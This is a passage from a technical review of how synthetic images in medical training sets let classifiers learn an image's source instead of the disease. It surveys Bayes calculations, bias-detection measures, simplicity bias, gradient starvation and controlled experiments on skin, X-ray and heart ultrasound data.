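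A learner that can detect the source has no reason to use the whole pool. For a real photograph, it starts from the odds among real photographs:

$$\frac{P(\text{malignant}\mid m,\text{real})}{P(\text{benign}\mid m,\text{real})} = \frac{p(m\mid \text{malignant},\text{real})}{p(m\mid \text{benign},\text{real})}\times\frac{100}{1000}.$$

A real mole might have an appearance that is four times as common among melanomas as among benign moles. If the learner does not use the source, and the synthetic melanomas look like real ones, the odds of melanoma are 4 to 1, so the learner gives a probability of 80% and labels the mole malignant. If it does use the source, the odds are 4 to 10, the probability is 29%, and the label is benign. It would then call a real mole malignant only if the mole's appearance were more than ten times as common among melanomas as among benign moles, just as it would if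 it had trained on the 1,100 real images alone.

For a synthetic image, the odds of malignant to benign are 900 to 0, so a classifier relying on these odds would label even one showing a plainly harmless mole as malignant.

A probability of 29% is correct for a clinic where one photographed mole in eleven is a melanoma. But the developer wanted a classifier that misses fewer melanomas, and this probability again reflects the original odds of 1 to 10.

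### Wasted images and harmful ones

The ideal learner learns nothing about disease from the synthetic images, but a developer can partly correct for this afterwards. The source divides every real image's odds of melanoma by the same factor of ten, so the ranking of the real images does not change, and neither does the AUROC on real patients. If the developer lowers the threshold from a probability of 1/2 to 1/11, the learner makes the same decisions on real moles as it would have made from equal starting odds. The new threshold does not add the variety of shapes and colours that the synthetic melanomas were supposed to provide.

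The problem is worse if the network learns to treat real images as healthy. It might detect the source, score well on nearly all the training images, and learn little about moles. It would then give all real patients much the same low score. Moving the threshold would not help, because the network would have no useful ranking of real patients. The synthetic images do harm in this case, because the same network would have learned more from the 1,100 real images alone.

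In the mole pool, the 100 real melanomas are the only evidence against "real means healthy". If the developer had no real melanomas and trained on 1,000 real benign images and 1,000 synthetic malignant ones, the odds of malignancy for a real photograph would be 0 to 1,000. Even an ideal learner would then label every patient healthy, because it would have no evidence that a real mole can be malignant.

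A developer can check whether the synthetic images helped by training the same network on the real images alone and comparing the two versions on real patients who were in neither training set. The comparison should use AUROC because a uniform shift in the predicted odds does not affect it. If the version trained with synthetic images scores about the same, those images added nothing useful, and if it scores lower, they did harm. If it scores higher, the network learned something useful about the disease from them despite the association between source and class.

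### When an association becomes a risk

A classifier receives only pixels, so it can exploit the association between source and class only if the source is detectable in the image. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) therefore measured two properties of any image attribute separately. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the class, and computing it requires only labels and records. Detectability is how well a network can predict the attribute from the image.

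The team, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, tested the idea on HAM10000, a public collection of skin photographs. In one experiment they applied heavy JPEG compression to 1,000 images, choosing malignant ones more often than benign ones. They then tested the trained classifiers on a set where every benign image was compressed and no malignant one was. As utility rose, the AUROC on this set fell below 0.5, so the classifiers ranked benign images above malignant ones more often than not. The team also linked very light compression to malignancy, but the networks could not detect it, and the AUROC changed by an average of only 0.0003.

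A high utility also distorts the obvious test of detectability, which is to train a network to predict the artefact from the image. Pavlak and colleagues recorded a fictitious artefact for some images, more often malignant ones, without changing any pixels. Networks trained to predict it still did well above chance, because they could recognise malignancy and guess from that. Similarly, a network that recognised melanoma perfectly but could not detect generation artefacts could call every malignant mole image synthetic and every benign one real, and be right for 95% of the pool.

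Pavlak and colleagues avoid this by measuring detectability within each class, using conditional mutual information. In the mole pool, this means testing whether a network can separate the 100 real melanomas from the 900 synthetic ones. The benign class cannot contribute because it has no synthetic images.

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, extended the method with a way to convert utility into a possible loss of performance. They add an artificial mark that a network is certain to detect, such as a watermark in a fixed place. The mark initially matches the class in every image, and they weaken the association by switching the mark in a random selection of images. They train a classifier at each strength of association and test it on images where the mark indicates the wrong class.

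On ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 skin images, the attribute with the highest utility was the year of collection. It scored 0.052 on a scale where 1 means that the attribute determines the class. The association in the mole example would score about 0.76, some fifteen times as high. The year was also easy to detect, probably because it was a proxy for the camera or the clinic. A fully detectable mark of about the same utility as the year could lower a classifier's AUROC by roughly 0.2 in the worst case, where the mark indicates the wrong class in every test image. That figure is an approximate upper bound, so it does not predict what would happen in a clinic.

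Whether a network relies on a cue also depends on how hard the disease is to recognise. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, point out that mutual information doesn't measure this or how hard the cue is to learn. In their example, the colour of a digit is tied to its identity. If a network receives the images in greyscale, the mutual information between colour and digit is unchanged, but the network cannot use the colour.

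One proposed measure, $K$, depends on the network. Computing it involves training the network twice, once in the ordinary way and once with extra weight on small groups, and then testing both versions on images from the group where performance is worst. $K$ is the logarithm of the probability that the reweighted version assigns to the correct labels of those images, divided by the probability that the ordinary version assigns to them. It was 1.35 for a benchmark of chest X-rays from CheXpert and 0.22 for a set of animals and plants from Asia and Europe, where the continent is hard to tell from the picture. The drawback is that $K$ requires test images from the worst group, which in the mole example would be real melanomas, the images the developer has fewest of.

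Müller and Berens express the association as a conditional prevalence, the share of images with the confounder that belong to the positive class. In Babu and colleagues' design, this share equals α when synthetic origin is the confounder and class 2 is the positive class. Müller and Berens trained classifiers with several values of this share and tested them all on images where it was 5%. Methods for suppressing shortcuts helped little when the training share was moderate, but at 95% most raised the AUROC by about 5 to 10 points. When the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the confounder was the patient's sex, the methods began to differ at lower shares than they did with artificial confounders in images of digits and eye scans. A "safe" threshold for α found on one task may therefore not hold for another.

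### A separate generator for each class

A developer could give each class the same mix, say 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic images. Phi and the mutual information would both be zero. But if one generator made all the benign images and another made all the malignant ones, a table with only two sources would hide an association:

| | Benign | Malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Generator A | 1,000 | 0 |
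| Generator B | 0 | 1,000 |

A rule that predicts an image's class only from its source (one of three) is right for all the synthetic images and half of the real ones, or 75% overall. The mutual information between source and class is half a bit.

A link between source and class matters only if a network can tell the generators apart, and research on everyday pictures suggests that it often can. *Attributing Fake Images to GANs* (2018) found that changing only the random seed used in training gave all of a GAN's images a distinct fingerprint. *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?* (2018) is closer to the medical case. It reported preliminary results in which GANs of the same design left clearly different fingerprints when trained on different datasets. A generator of benign moles and a generator of melanomas would differ at least in their training data. *Fingerprints of Super Resolution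 Networks* (2024) tested programs that enlarge and sharpen pictures, in 30 groups of three that differed only in their random seed. A trained classifier told the members of a group apart significantly better than an older method based on averaged noise.

One contrary result comes from *Towards Discovery and Attribution of Open-world GAN Generated Images* (2021), where a method that groups images without knowing their sources failed to recognise GANs with different seeds as separate sources. A diagnostic classifier has an easier task, because the class label of every synthetic image also identifies its generator.

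This arrangement has equal numbers of real images in the two classes, so an ideal learner has no reason to treat "real" as "healthy". The synthetic images are likely to be wasted, however, since the learner can sort them by generator and learn nothing about moles from them. The fault is also hard to confirm, because each generator appears in only one class. Generators therefore cannot be compared within a class, and a network that separates A from B may be recognising melanoma.

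Using one generator for all classes weakens the link between source and class. In *Enhancing Fetal Plane Classification Accuracy with Data Augmentation Using Diffusion Models* (2025), a single diffusion model, conditioned on the class label, generated 5,000 ultrasound images for each of six classes. But a shared generator may still leave different artefacts in different classes. RoentGen, for example, cut off part of the lungs mainly in X-rays without lung opacity.

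Adding equal numbers of synthetic images to each class does not make source and class independent either, unless the classes also have equal numbers of real images. Suppose the developer adds 5,000 synthetic images to each class of moles. The classifier can now learn something about melanoma from the synthetic images, because their source no longer indicates their class, and the mutual information falls to 0.05 bits. But the real images still include 1,000 benign moles and only 100 malignant ones. To make source and class independent while keeping all the real images, the developer would have to generate benign and malignant images in the same 10 to 1 ratio, which would leave the pool as unbalanced as before.

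### Balanced classes, unbalanced subgroups

With subgroups such as sex or scanner, a table of source and class can look perfect while the source still gives the class away. Suppose most of a hospital's diseased patients went through scanner A and most of its healthy ones through scanner B. The developer generates the missing combinations until each scanner has 900 healthy and 900 diseased images:

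| | Healthy | Diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner A, real | 100 | 900 |
| Scanner A, synthetic | 800 | 0 |
| Scanner B, real | 900 | 100 |
| Scanner B, synthetic | 0 | 800 |

The scanner alone does not predict the class, and neither does the source alone, since each class has 1,000 real and 800 synthetic images. Using both, however, one can classify 3,400 of the 3,600 images correctly, or 94%. For real patients, the rule is "scanner A means diseased, scanner B means healthy", which is the bias that the developer set out to remove.

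Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, proved that no choice of synthetic images avoids this entirely. Let $Y$ be the class, $B$ the subgroup and $G$ the source. Their Theorem 1, as it stands in the version that the computer vision conference ECCV accepted in 2024, starts from a real dataset $D$ in which class depends on subgroup, so that $P_D(Y\mid B) \neq P_D(Y)$. If $\bar{D}$ is that dataset plus any synthetic images whatever, then

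$$P_{\bar D}(Y\mid B,G) \neq P_{\bar D}(Y).$$

In words, class still depends on the pair of subgroup and source.

The proof can be short. Suppose that class did not depend on the pair. Then the mix of classes would be the same in every combination of subgroup and source, including the real images of each subgroup. But the real images in $\bar{D}$ are exactly the images of $D$, so for every subgroup $b$

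$$P_D(Y\mid B=b) = P_{\bar D}(Y\mid B=b, G=\text{real}) = P_{\bar D}(Y).$$

The right-hand side is the same for every $b$, so class would not depend on subgroup in $D$, which contradicts the starting assumption. Adding other images cannot change the bias within the real data.

Qraitem and colleagues use a longer argument based on counts, and the current version of their paper also assumes that two classes lean towards opposite subgroups, as in the scanner example. The short proof does not need this assumption. If 90% of diseased patients and 60% of healthy ones were men, both classes would lean towards men, but class would still depend on sex, so the conclusion would still hold.

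Under the theorem, source alone need not predict class, and it does not in the scanner table. The theorem also sets no minimum strength for the dependence, which may be too weak to matter, and it concerns only the make-up of the dataset. If the synthetic images were indistinguishable from real ones, the counts would be the same, but a classifier could not use the pair. Qraitem and colleagues assume that the two kinds of image differ, and their remedy is to train on them in separate stages.

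The result also depends on keeping all the real images. A developer could discard 800 real images of diseased patients from scanner A and 800 of healthy patients from scanner B, leaving 100 for each combination of class and scanner, and then add the same number of synthetic images to each combination. Class would no longer depend on scanner, source or the two together, but only 400 of the 2,000 real images would remain.

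A developer looking for this kind of association needs a table of image counts with a row for each combination of subgroup and source. Two sexes, three scanners and two sources make twelve rows, and with only 100 real images of the rare class, some of the counts will be too small to be informative. If nobody recorded which scanner took each image, the developer cannot make the table.

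## Why a network follows the source instead of the disease

A classifier trained on real healthy images and mostly synthetic diseased ones may learn the source of each image, real or synthetic, instead of the disease. The argument that it will do so has four premises: the source is readable from the pixels, it predicts the class in the training set, it is easier to learn than the disease, and once the loss is low, further learning can reduce it only slightly. Each of these can fail, and most of the evidence for them comes from toy data and everyday pictures.

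### Reading the source from the pixels

Networks trained to recognise where a medical image came from usually succeed. Zech and colleagues' network could identify the hospital system, and Shahriyar and colleagues' probe could distinguish synthetic X-rays from NIH X-rays. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a network that almost always identified which of four public collections a chest X-ray came from, compared with 25% accuracy for random guessing. All four collections contain real images, so this result applies to synthetic images only by analogy.

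These networks were trained to identify the source, while a diagnostic network is trained to identify the disease, but the two tasks overlap in a mixed training set. At α = 1, where one class is entirely real and the other entirely synthetic, both tasks use the same images, divided into the same two groups. At α = 0.95, the diagnostic labels are source labels with 5% errors. Some traces, however, may be too faint for any network to detect. When Pavlak and colleagues tied very light JPEG compression to malignancy, it had no effect.

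### Two cues in conflict

Part of the effect needs no peculiarity of neural networks. Suppose that two cues are available for each image. The disease cue points to the correct class with probability $q$ and the source cue with probability α. The classes are equally common, and the cues err independently of each other within each class. By Bayes' rule, an ideal learner adds their log-odds:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{class 1}\mid\text{cues})}{P(\text{class 2}\mid\text{cues})} = \pm\log\frac{q}{1-q}\;\pm\;\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},$$

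with a plus sign for a cue that points to class 1 and a minus sign for one that points to class 2.

With $q$ = 0.8 and α = 0.95, the disease cue contributes 1.39 to the log-odds and the source cue contributes 2.94. When the cues disagree, the log-odds favour the class that the source indicates by 1.56, so the learner gives that class a probability of 83%. This is the right decision for the training set, where following the source raises accuracy from 80% to 95%.

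In a broken combination, a pairing of source and class that was rare or absent in training, the source cue indicates the wrong class. If α is below $q$, the learner follows the disease cue and classifies a fraction $q$ of these images correctly. Once α exceeds $q$, it follows the source cue and gets them all wrong. A harder diagnosis has a lower $q$, so the learner switches to the source cue at a weaker association between source and class. At α = 0.9, for example, it still follows the disease cue for a disease it can recognise 95% of the time, but not for one it can recognise 80% of the time.

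The drop is sudden only because the disease cue is a plain yes or no. Real disease evidence varies in strength, and a large, obvious tumour can outweigh the source where a faint one can't. If the evidence is a score that follows a bell curve of the same width in each class, the ideal learner's accuracy on broken combinations falls gradually:

| α | Yes-or-no cue, right 80% of the time | Graded cue, right 80% of the time | Graded cue, right 95% of the time |
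|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 73% | 94% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 32% | 84% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 18% | 77% |
| 0.99 | 0% | 3% | 60% |

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment close to the yes-or-no case. A network had to sort handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9), but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so the shape of a digit could predict its label at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label 90% of the time in one training set and 80% in the other, so an ideal learner would follow colour whenever it and shape disagreed. On test images where colour matched the label only 10% of the time, the network scored 23.7%. The same kind of network trained on grey digits scored 73.0%.

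This account is incomplete. If the disease is always visible in the image, $q$ is 1 and the log-odds of $q$ are infinite, so an ideal learner ignores the source at any α below 1. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that networks follow shortcuts even in tasks of this kind, where the shortcut adds no information. Explaining this requires a bias toward some features over others.

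### Which features are easier to learn

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the easiest predictive feature and neglect harder ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured it on artificial data where they could define "easy" exactly. They counted how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes as well as possible using a given feature. One feature needed a single straight cut, while the others arranged the two classes in five or seven alternating bands and needed several.

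When every feature predicted the class perfectly, the networks used only the simplest one. Shuffling its values between examples reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the others had no effect, even when there were 249 banded features and only one simple one. The team then added noise to the simple feature, which limited it to 95% accuracy, and left the seven-band features perfectly predictive. Fully connected networks still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95%. Without that feature, the same networks learned the bands and reached 100%, so they had been capable of using the more accurate features.

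Shah and colleagues repeated the test with pictures, stacking a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks classified the pairs by the digit and ignored the vehicle, though one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs. These images are still constructed, and Morwani, Batra and colleagues note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature.

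In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how readily a network can extract it. They compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data and counted reliance on the shortcut as bias only where it exceeded that classifier's. In one test, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the class. A network given a larger circle relied too much on its colour, even when the square's colour was the better predictor.

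They found the same with pictures of land birds and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds. As the background became a better predictor of the bird type in training, accuracy on mismatched pictures fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background's share of the picture or removing its colour made the network rely more on the bird.

By this reasoning, a trace that covers the whole image, such as missing scanner noise, should be more available than a lesion a few millimetres wide. A second optic disc or a pacemaker with fuzzy edges might be less available than a whole-image trace because it occupies only a small area. Artefacts may also differ in where a network picks them up. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, found that diffuse and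 localised shortcuts show up differently across a network's layers.

Predictivity and availability may not be fully separable in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation with the true label. A higher α might therefore make the source easier to learn as well as more informative.

This explanation holds only if the source is easier to learn than the disease. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) show what happens when the shortcut is harder. They stacked two pictures, as Shah and colleagues had, so that each predicted the class perfectly in training. Then they blanked the top picture, which served as the shortcut, and tested whether the network could still classify the bottom one. They measured difficulty by prediction depth, which is roughly the number of layers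 a network needs before its answer settles.

| Task (bottom picture) | Shortcut (top picture) | Shortcut harder than task? | Accuracy with shortcut blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat or dress | Plane or car | yes | 99.0% |
| Coat or dress | Handwritten 0 or 1 | no | 50.8% |
| Two Japanese characters | Plane or car | yes | 98.3% |
| Two Japanese characters | Handwritten 0 or 1 | no | 50.5% |

The correlation was perfect in all four rows, so whether the shortcut did harm depended only on difficulty. A generation artefact that was harder to detect than a large pleural effusion might do no harm.

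None of these experiments compared how hard it is to detect a generation artefact with how hard it is to detect a disease. Indirect evidence suggests that the source is often easy to detect, since Shahriyar and colleagues needed only six pixel statistics to separate most synthetic X-rays from real ones. Many diagnoses are harder than that. Babu and colleagues propose the same explanation for why accuracy fell more steeply on heart ultrasound than on digits, but they did not test it.

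### How an easy feature uses up the training signal

A small logistic regression shows how learning one feature can slow the learning of another. Let the class be $y = +1$ or $-1$, and let two features match it in every image: a disease feature $x_d = y$ and a source feature $x_s = 3y$, which is easier to learn because it is three times as large. The model computes a score $f = w_d x_d + w_s x_s$ and gives class +1 the probability $1/(1+e^{-f})$. Write $m = yf$ for the margin, which is large when the model is confident and correct. Each small step of gradient descent then changes the weights in proportion to

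$$\Delta w_d \propto \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}, \qquad \Delta w_s \propto \frac{3}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The shared factor $1/(1+e^m)$ is the probability the model assigns to the wrong class. It starts at one half and shrinks as predictions improve, whichever feature improves them. If both weights start at zero, $w_s$ stays three times as large as $w_d$, and since the source feature is also three times as large, it supplies nine tenths of the margin.

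The table compares this model with one that has only the disease feature. Training time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

| Training time | Disease part of margin, with source | Signal left | Disease part of margin, without source | Signal left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.010 | 2.18 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.001 | 4.57 | 0.010 |

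At time 10, the model with the source has a tenth as much training signal left as the other model and has learned about a fifth as much about the disease. On an image that breaks the usual pairing of source and disease, the source contributes −4.11 and the disease only +0.46, so the model very confidently predicts the wrong class, giving the correct one a probability of about 2.5%.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues define it more precisely, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in a simplified, linearised network trained with the usual classification loss. They also show it in a small network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two groups of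 points whose horizontal and vertical positions were both informative. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both positions and drew a curved boundary. When a small shift opened a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through, the network ignored the vertical position. Longer training and several common forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

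The logistic regression does not fully explain why a network follows the source, however. Its training signal never reaches zero, so the disease weight keeps growing slowly. If no combination of weights classifies every image correctly, the loss has a single best solution. Tripling a feature then only divides its final weight by three, and a linear model trained for long enough ends up with the log-odds of the ideal learner. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear models showed little bias towards the more available feature. But they also found that a single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced the bias and that more layers increased it, and diagnostic networks have many such layers.

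Gradient starvation is not always harmful. Pezeshki and colleagues note that a network that ignores weak features may overfit less, provided that the strong feature still predicts the class where the network is used. An image's source does not predict disease in clinical use, because every patient's image is real.

### Whether the training set contains counterexamples

At α = 1, the synthetic training images are exactly the diseased ones. A network can therefore classify every training image correctly by detecting either the disease or the source, and adding more images of the same kind would not change this. Which rule it learns depends on the network and on how easy each cue is to learn, as in the stacked pictures.

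When α is below 1, the source predicts the wrong label for some images. A network that relies on the source misclassifies these images with high confidence, so the factor $1/(1+e^m)$ is close to 1 for them and close to 0 for the rest. In the mole example, the 100 real melanomas would keep pushing the network to learn features of the disease. This is the main objection to the claim that training stops rewarding further learning.

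But a network can also reach a low loss by memorising those 100 photographs. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, argue that large models tend towards whichever solution requires less memorising. In the mole pool, a network that used the source would have to memorise 100 of the 2,000 images, while one that used a disease cue with 80% accuracy would have to memorise about 400.

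Sagawa and colleagues tested the idea on 3,000 artificial examples, 90% of which agreed with the shortcut. Large models fitted all of them but misclassified about 55% of new examples in their worst group. The best smaller model, which could not memorise every example, misclassified 28.5% of new examples in its worst group. The training already gave extra weight to the rare groups, so a developer cannot assume that weighting real melanomas more heavily will solve the problem. When half the examples contradicted the shortcut, large models did better than small ones.

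Limiting the size of the model does not always prevent shortcut learning either. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples. One input always gave the correct class. Another, the shortcut, was ten times as large but matched the class only 90% of the time, and the rest were random noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model classified every training example correctly but scored below 40% on a test set where the shortcut was usually wrong. It had used the shortcut for most training examples and combinations of noise for the exceptions. The training classes did not overlap, so there was no single best solution. Gradient descent on such data approaches the solution that separates the classes with the smallest weights, which favours the shortcut because a large input needs only a small weight.

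Even a fairly large number of counterexamples may not stop a network from learning a shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs. Few of the blond people were men, but the training set of 162,000 images still included 1,387 of them. The network classified 94.6% of test images correctly overall, but only 40.4% in the subgroup where it did worst. Hair colour is plainly visible, so this failure cannot be explained by the target being hard to see, as a disease may be.

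Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) describe the same sequence in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. The network first uses the shortcut to fit the majority of examples, then overfits the exceptions. Li et al. propose classifiers that have to model the whole image instead.

### What the network learned beforehand

Developers usually build a medical classifier by taking a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and training it further on medical images. In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared ImageNet with RadImageNet for this initial training. RadImageNet is a medical collection that includes computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance and ultrasound images but no X-rays.

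Researchers altered real chest X-rays and CT scans in one of three ways: they added a small tag, filtered out the highest frequencies, or added random noise like that from photon counting. The effects of the filter and the noise were too faint to see. In the training data, they altered only diseased images, as in rare-class augmentation, and varied the share altered from none to all. In the reversed test, they altered healthy images instead.

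On CT scans with the tag, the ImageNet network's AUROC in the reversed test fell from 0.84 to 0.02 as the association between the tag and disease grew, while the RadImageNet network's ended at 0.22. With the filter, the ImageNet network's AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.01, but the RadImageNet network's fell only from 0.83 to 0.60. The two networks did about equally well on ordinary test images, where the alteration still indicated disease, so a developer comparing their usual scores would not have noticed the difference.

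The filter is the most relevant of these alterations because a diffusion model's decoder is also likely to remove high frequencies. But Juodelyte and colleagues tested no generated images and used only convolutional networks. Their training sets were also small, with 500 CT images and 248 X-rays for the lung-mass tasks.

Medical pretraining did not help everywhere. On X-rays with added noise, both networks relied heavily on the noise, perhaps because RadImageNet contains no X-rays and the grain of X-ray noise is uncommon in the scans it contains. When the cue was the patient's sex, which is closer to a real confounder, RadImageNet's advantage was smaller.

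Random initialisation did not protect networks from the shortcuts either. On X-rays, randomly initialised networks seemed unaffected only because they tended to classify every image as healthy. On CT scans, where the classes were balanced, their performance fell about as much as that of the ImageNet networks.

Both pretrained networks relied less on noise when every image contained some and only the amount differed between classes. A generator that adds no scanner noise may therefore create a stronger shortcut than one that adds slightly too little.

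## Controlled tests with broken combinations

Babu and colleagues tested the argument with generated images. For each value of α (the share of class 1 that is real and of class 2 that is synthetic), they trained a classifier and measured its accuracy separately on real and synthetic test images of each class. When α is far from one half, two of these four groups are broken combinations.

They did this for two tasks. In the first, they trained a small convolutional network to distinguish 2s from 4s in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using 6,000 training images per class and 1,000 test images per cell. The second task used CAMUS, a public collection of heart ultrasound images showing either two-chamber or four-chamber views. They trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, to distinguish the two views, using 400 training images per class and 100 test images per cell. A diffusion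 model generated the synthetic ultrasound images.

In both tasks, accuracy on the broken combinations was steady around α = 0.5 and fell almost to zero at α = 0 and α = 1. The fall was steeper for the heart views than for the digits.

### Why zero is worse than chance

A classifier that had learned nothing would get about half of the images right, so near-zero accuracy takes some explaining. Here is what four simple rules would score after training at α = 1, where class 1 was all real and class 2 all synthetic:

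| Rule | Real, class 1 | Synthetic, class 2 | Real, class 2 (broken) | Synthetic, class 1 (broken) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the digit or view | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Guess | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always answer "class 1" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Source only | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Only the source-only rule fails in both broken cells while succeeding in the other two. A classifier that is wrong about nearly every broken image must detect the source of nearly every one and base its predictions on it. An accuracy of 50% would be much harder to interpret, because the network could be guessing, or following the source for half the images and the anatomy for the other half.

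The two ends of the scale also serve as controls for each other, because only the pairing in the training set changes between them. Real images of class 1 are a common pairing at α = 1 and a broken one at α = 0. The network did well on them at α = 1 and got nearly all of them wrong at α = 0, so the failure can't be due to those images being hard to classify.

Sampling error does not explain this result, because a network that got none of 100 images right would be very unlikely to have a true accuracy above 4%. The middle of the curve is less certain, because an accuracy of 90% measured on 100 images could be off by about six percentage points either way. Babu and colleagues published their results only as curves, so small differences near α = 0.5 are hard to judge. They conclude that networks often exploit the difference between real and synthetic images. Their experiments show that this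 can happen, but they covered only two tasks, with one network design for each, so they provide little evidence of how often it happens.

### Are medical images more vulnerable?

Babu and colleagues read the steeper fall on heart ultrasound as a sign that harder tasks are more exposed, which agrees with the log-odds calculation for an ideal learner. But the two experiments also differed in the network, the length of training and the number of images. The last of these may matter most, since the same α leaves very different numbers of counterexamples:

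| α | Counterexamples per class, digits | Counterexamples per class, heart views |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 60 | 4 |

A network can memorise 20 ultrasound images far more easily than 300 digits, and ResNet-18 can memorise more than a small network. The steeper curve might therefore have appeared even if heart views were as easy to recognise as digits. Training ResNet-18 on 400 digits per class would have helped to separate the explanations. Without that comparison, the experiment supports the claim that the fault can occur in medical images, but not that medical images are especially prone to it.

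Another limitation is that Babu and colleagues tested only whether the network could tell two views of the heart apart, not whether it could diagnose disease. The views differ in the layout of the whole picture, and a cardiologist would seldom confuse them. The network ignored this obvious difference, which suggests that it would also ignore a small tumour, but that is an inference. The only remedy they tested was balancing the sources.

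### The generators behind the heart images

The ultrasound generator came from *Echo from noise* (Stojanovski, Hermida and colleagues, 2023), and its design affects how to read the result. The model takes a map that outlines the left ventricle, its muscle and the left atrium, and generates a matching ultrasound image. The team trained two models, one for each view.

At α = 0.5, a network could therefore classify the synthetic images by generator and only the real ones by anatomy. Good accuracy on real images is still evidence that it learned the views, but good accuracy on synthetic images might come from recognising the generator.

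At α = 1, the network saw synthetic images of only one view in training. A separate model generated each view, so the synthetic test images of the other view came from a model whose output the network had not seen. It put nearly all of them in the wrong class, which suggests that it recognised something the two models' images had in common, perhaps a trace of the models' shared design or of the processing applied to both sets of images. Shahriyar and colleagues found similar transfer between two generators of chest X-rays. A probe fitted on synthetic images from Cheff alone detected 4,689 of 5,000 images from SynthCheX, and one fitted on SynthCheX alone detected 886 of 1,000 from Cheff. Some of this transfer may again have come from differences between hospitals rather than from image generation.

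The generators may also have been trained on images from some of the real test patients. CAMUS has 500 patients, and Stojanovski and colleagues trained each generator on images from 450 of them. If Babu and colleagues used one real image per patient and view, with 400 for training and 100 for testing, then at least 50 of the test patients were among those 450. They could have avoided this overlap by taking two images from each of the other 50 patients. Because the synthetic training images would have resembled those patients' hearts, any overlap should have made the real test images easier, so it can't explain a score near zero.

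Poor synthetic anatomy is also an unlikely cause. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a network to outline the heart using only synthetic images, then tested it on 50 real patients whose scans were not used to train the image generators. Its outlines had a Dice score of 88.6% for overlap with experts' outlines, where 100% is a perfect match. A network trained on real images scored 87.1%. The synthetic training set was larger, so the comparison is not equal, but the synthetic images clearly contained enough anatomy to learn from. Because the first network's training images were all synthetic, it could not use an image's source as a clue to the correct outline.

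### One real class among nine synthetic ones

No independent team appears to have repeated either of these tests. The closest experiment, by Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026) in *Data Safety*, used small everyday photographs in ten classes, such as ships, birds and frogs, and synthetic versions made by Stable Diffusion. Networks trained on the synthetic set did badly on real frogs, so the team replaced the synthetic frog images with real ones and left the other nine classes synthetic. They were interested in rare-class augmentation, but their setup reverses it, with one class real and the rest generated.

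Networks that relied entirely on the source would have called every real test photograph a frog, and all three networks moved some way towards this. The share of real frogs they recognised rose by 66 to 92 percentage points, while the share of their "frog" answers that were correct fell by 42 to 69 points. In every network, the share of real pictures recognised fell for all nine other classes, by 16 to 19 points on average.

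Losses ranged from 26 to 35 points for real birds but only 1 to 15 for ships. This is roughly what we would expect if the network's predictions depended on both the source and the content of an image, since a ship looks nothing like a frog but a small blurred bird might. Another possible explanation is that the synthetic frogs had been unusually poor, and a network that finally learned what frogs look like may have begun to misclassify other small animals as frogs. Paxton and colleagues say that replacing one class upset the balance of learning, and they do not describe the effect as a shortcut.

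Another of their experiments makes the ordinary explanation somewhat less convincing. Replacing one class in ten with real images makes about a tenth of the training set real. When the team instead made 10% of every class real, the networks' F1 score for frogs (which combines the share of frogs found with the share of "frog" answers that are right) improved substantially. With all the real images in the frog class, that score rose by about 0.2 for two networks and fell by 0.06 for the third, despite the far larger number of real frogs. The team also had a second synthetic set of much better quality. Replacing the frogs in that set with real ones would have been a cleaner control, because it would have changed the source of the class with less change in quality.

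### Breast scans from two collections

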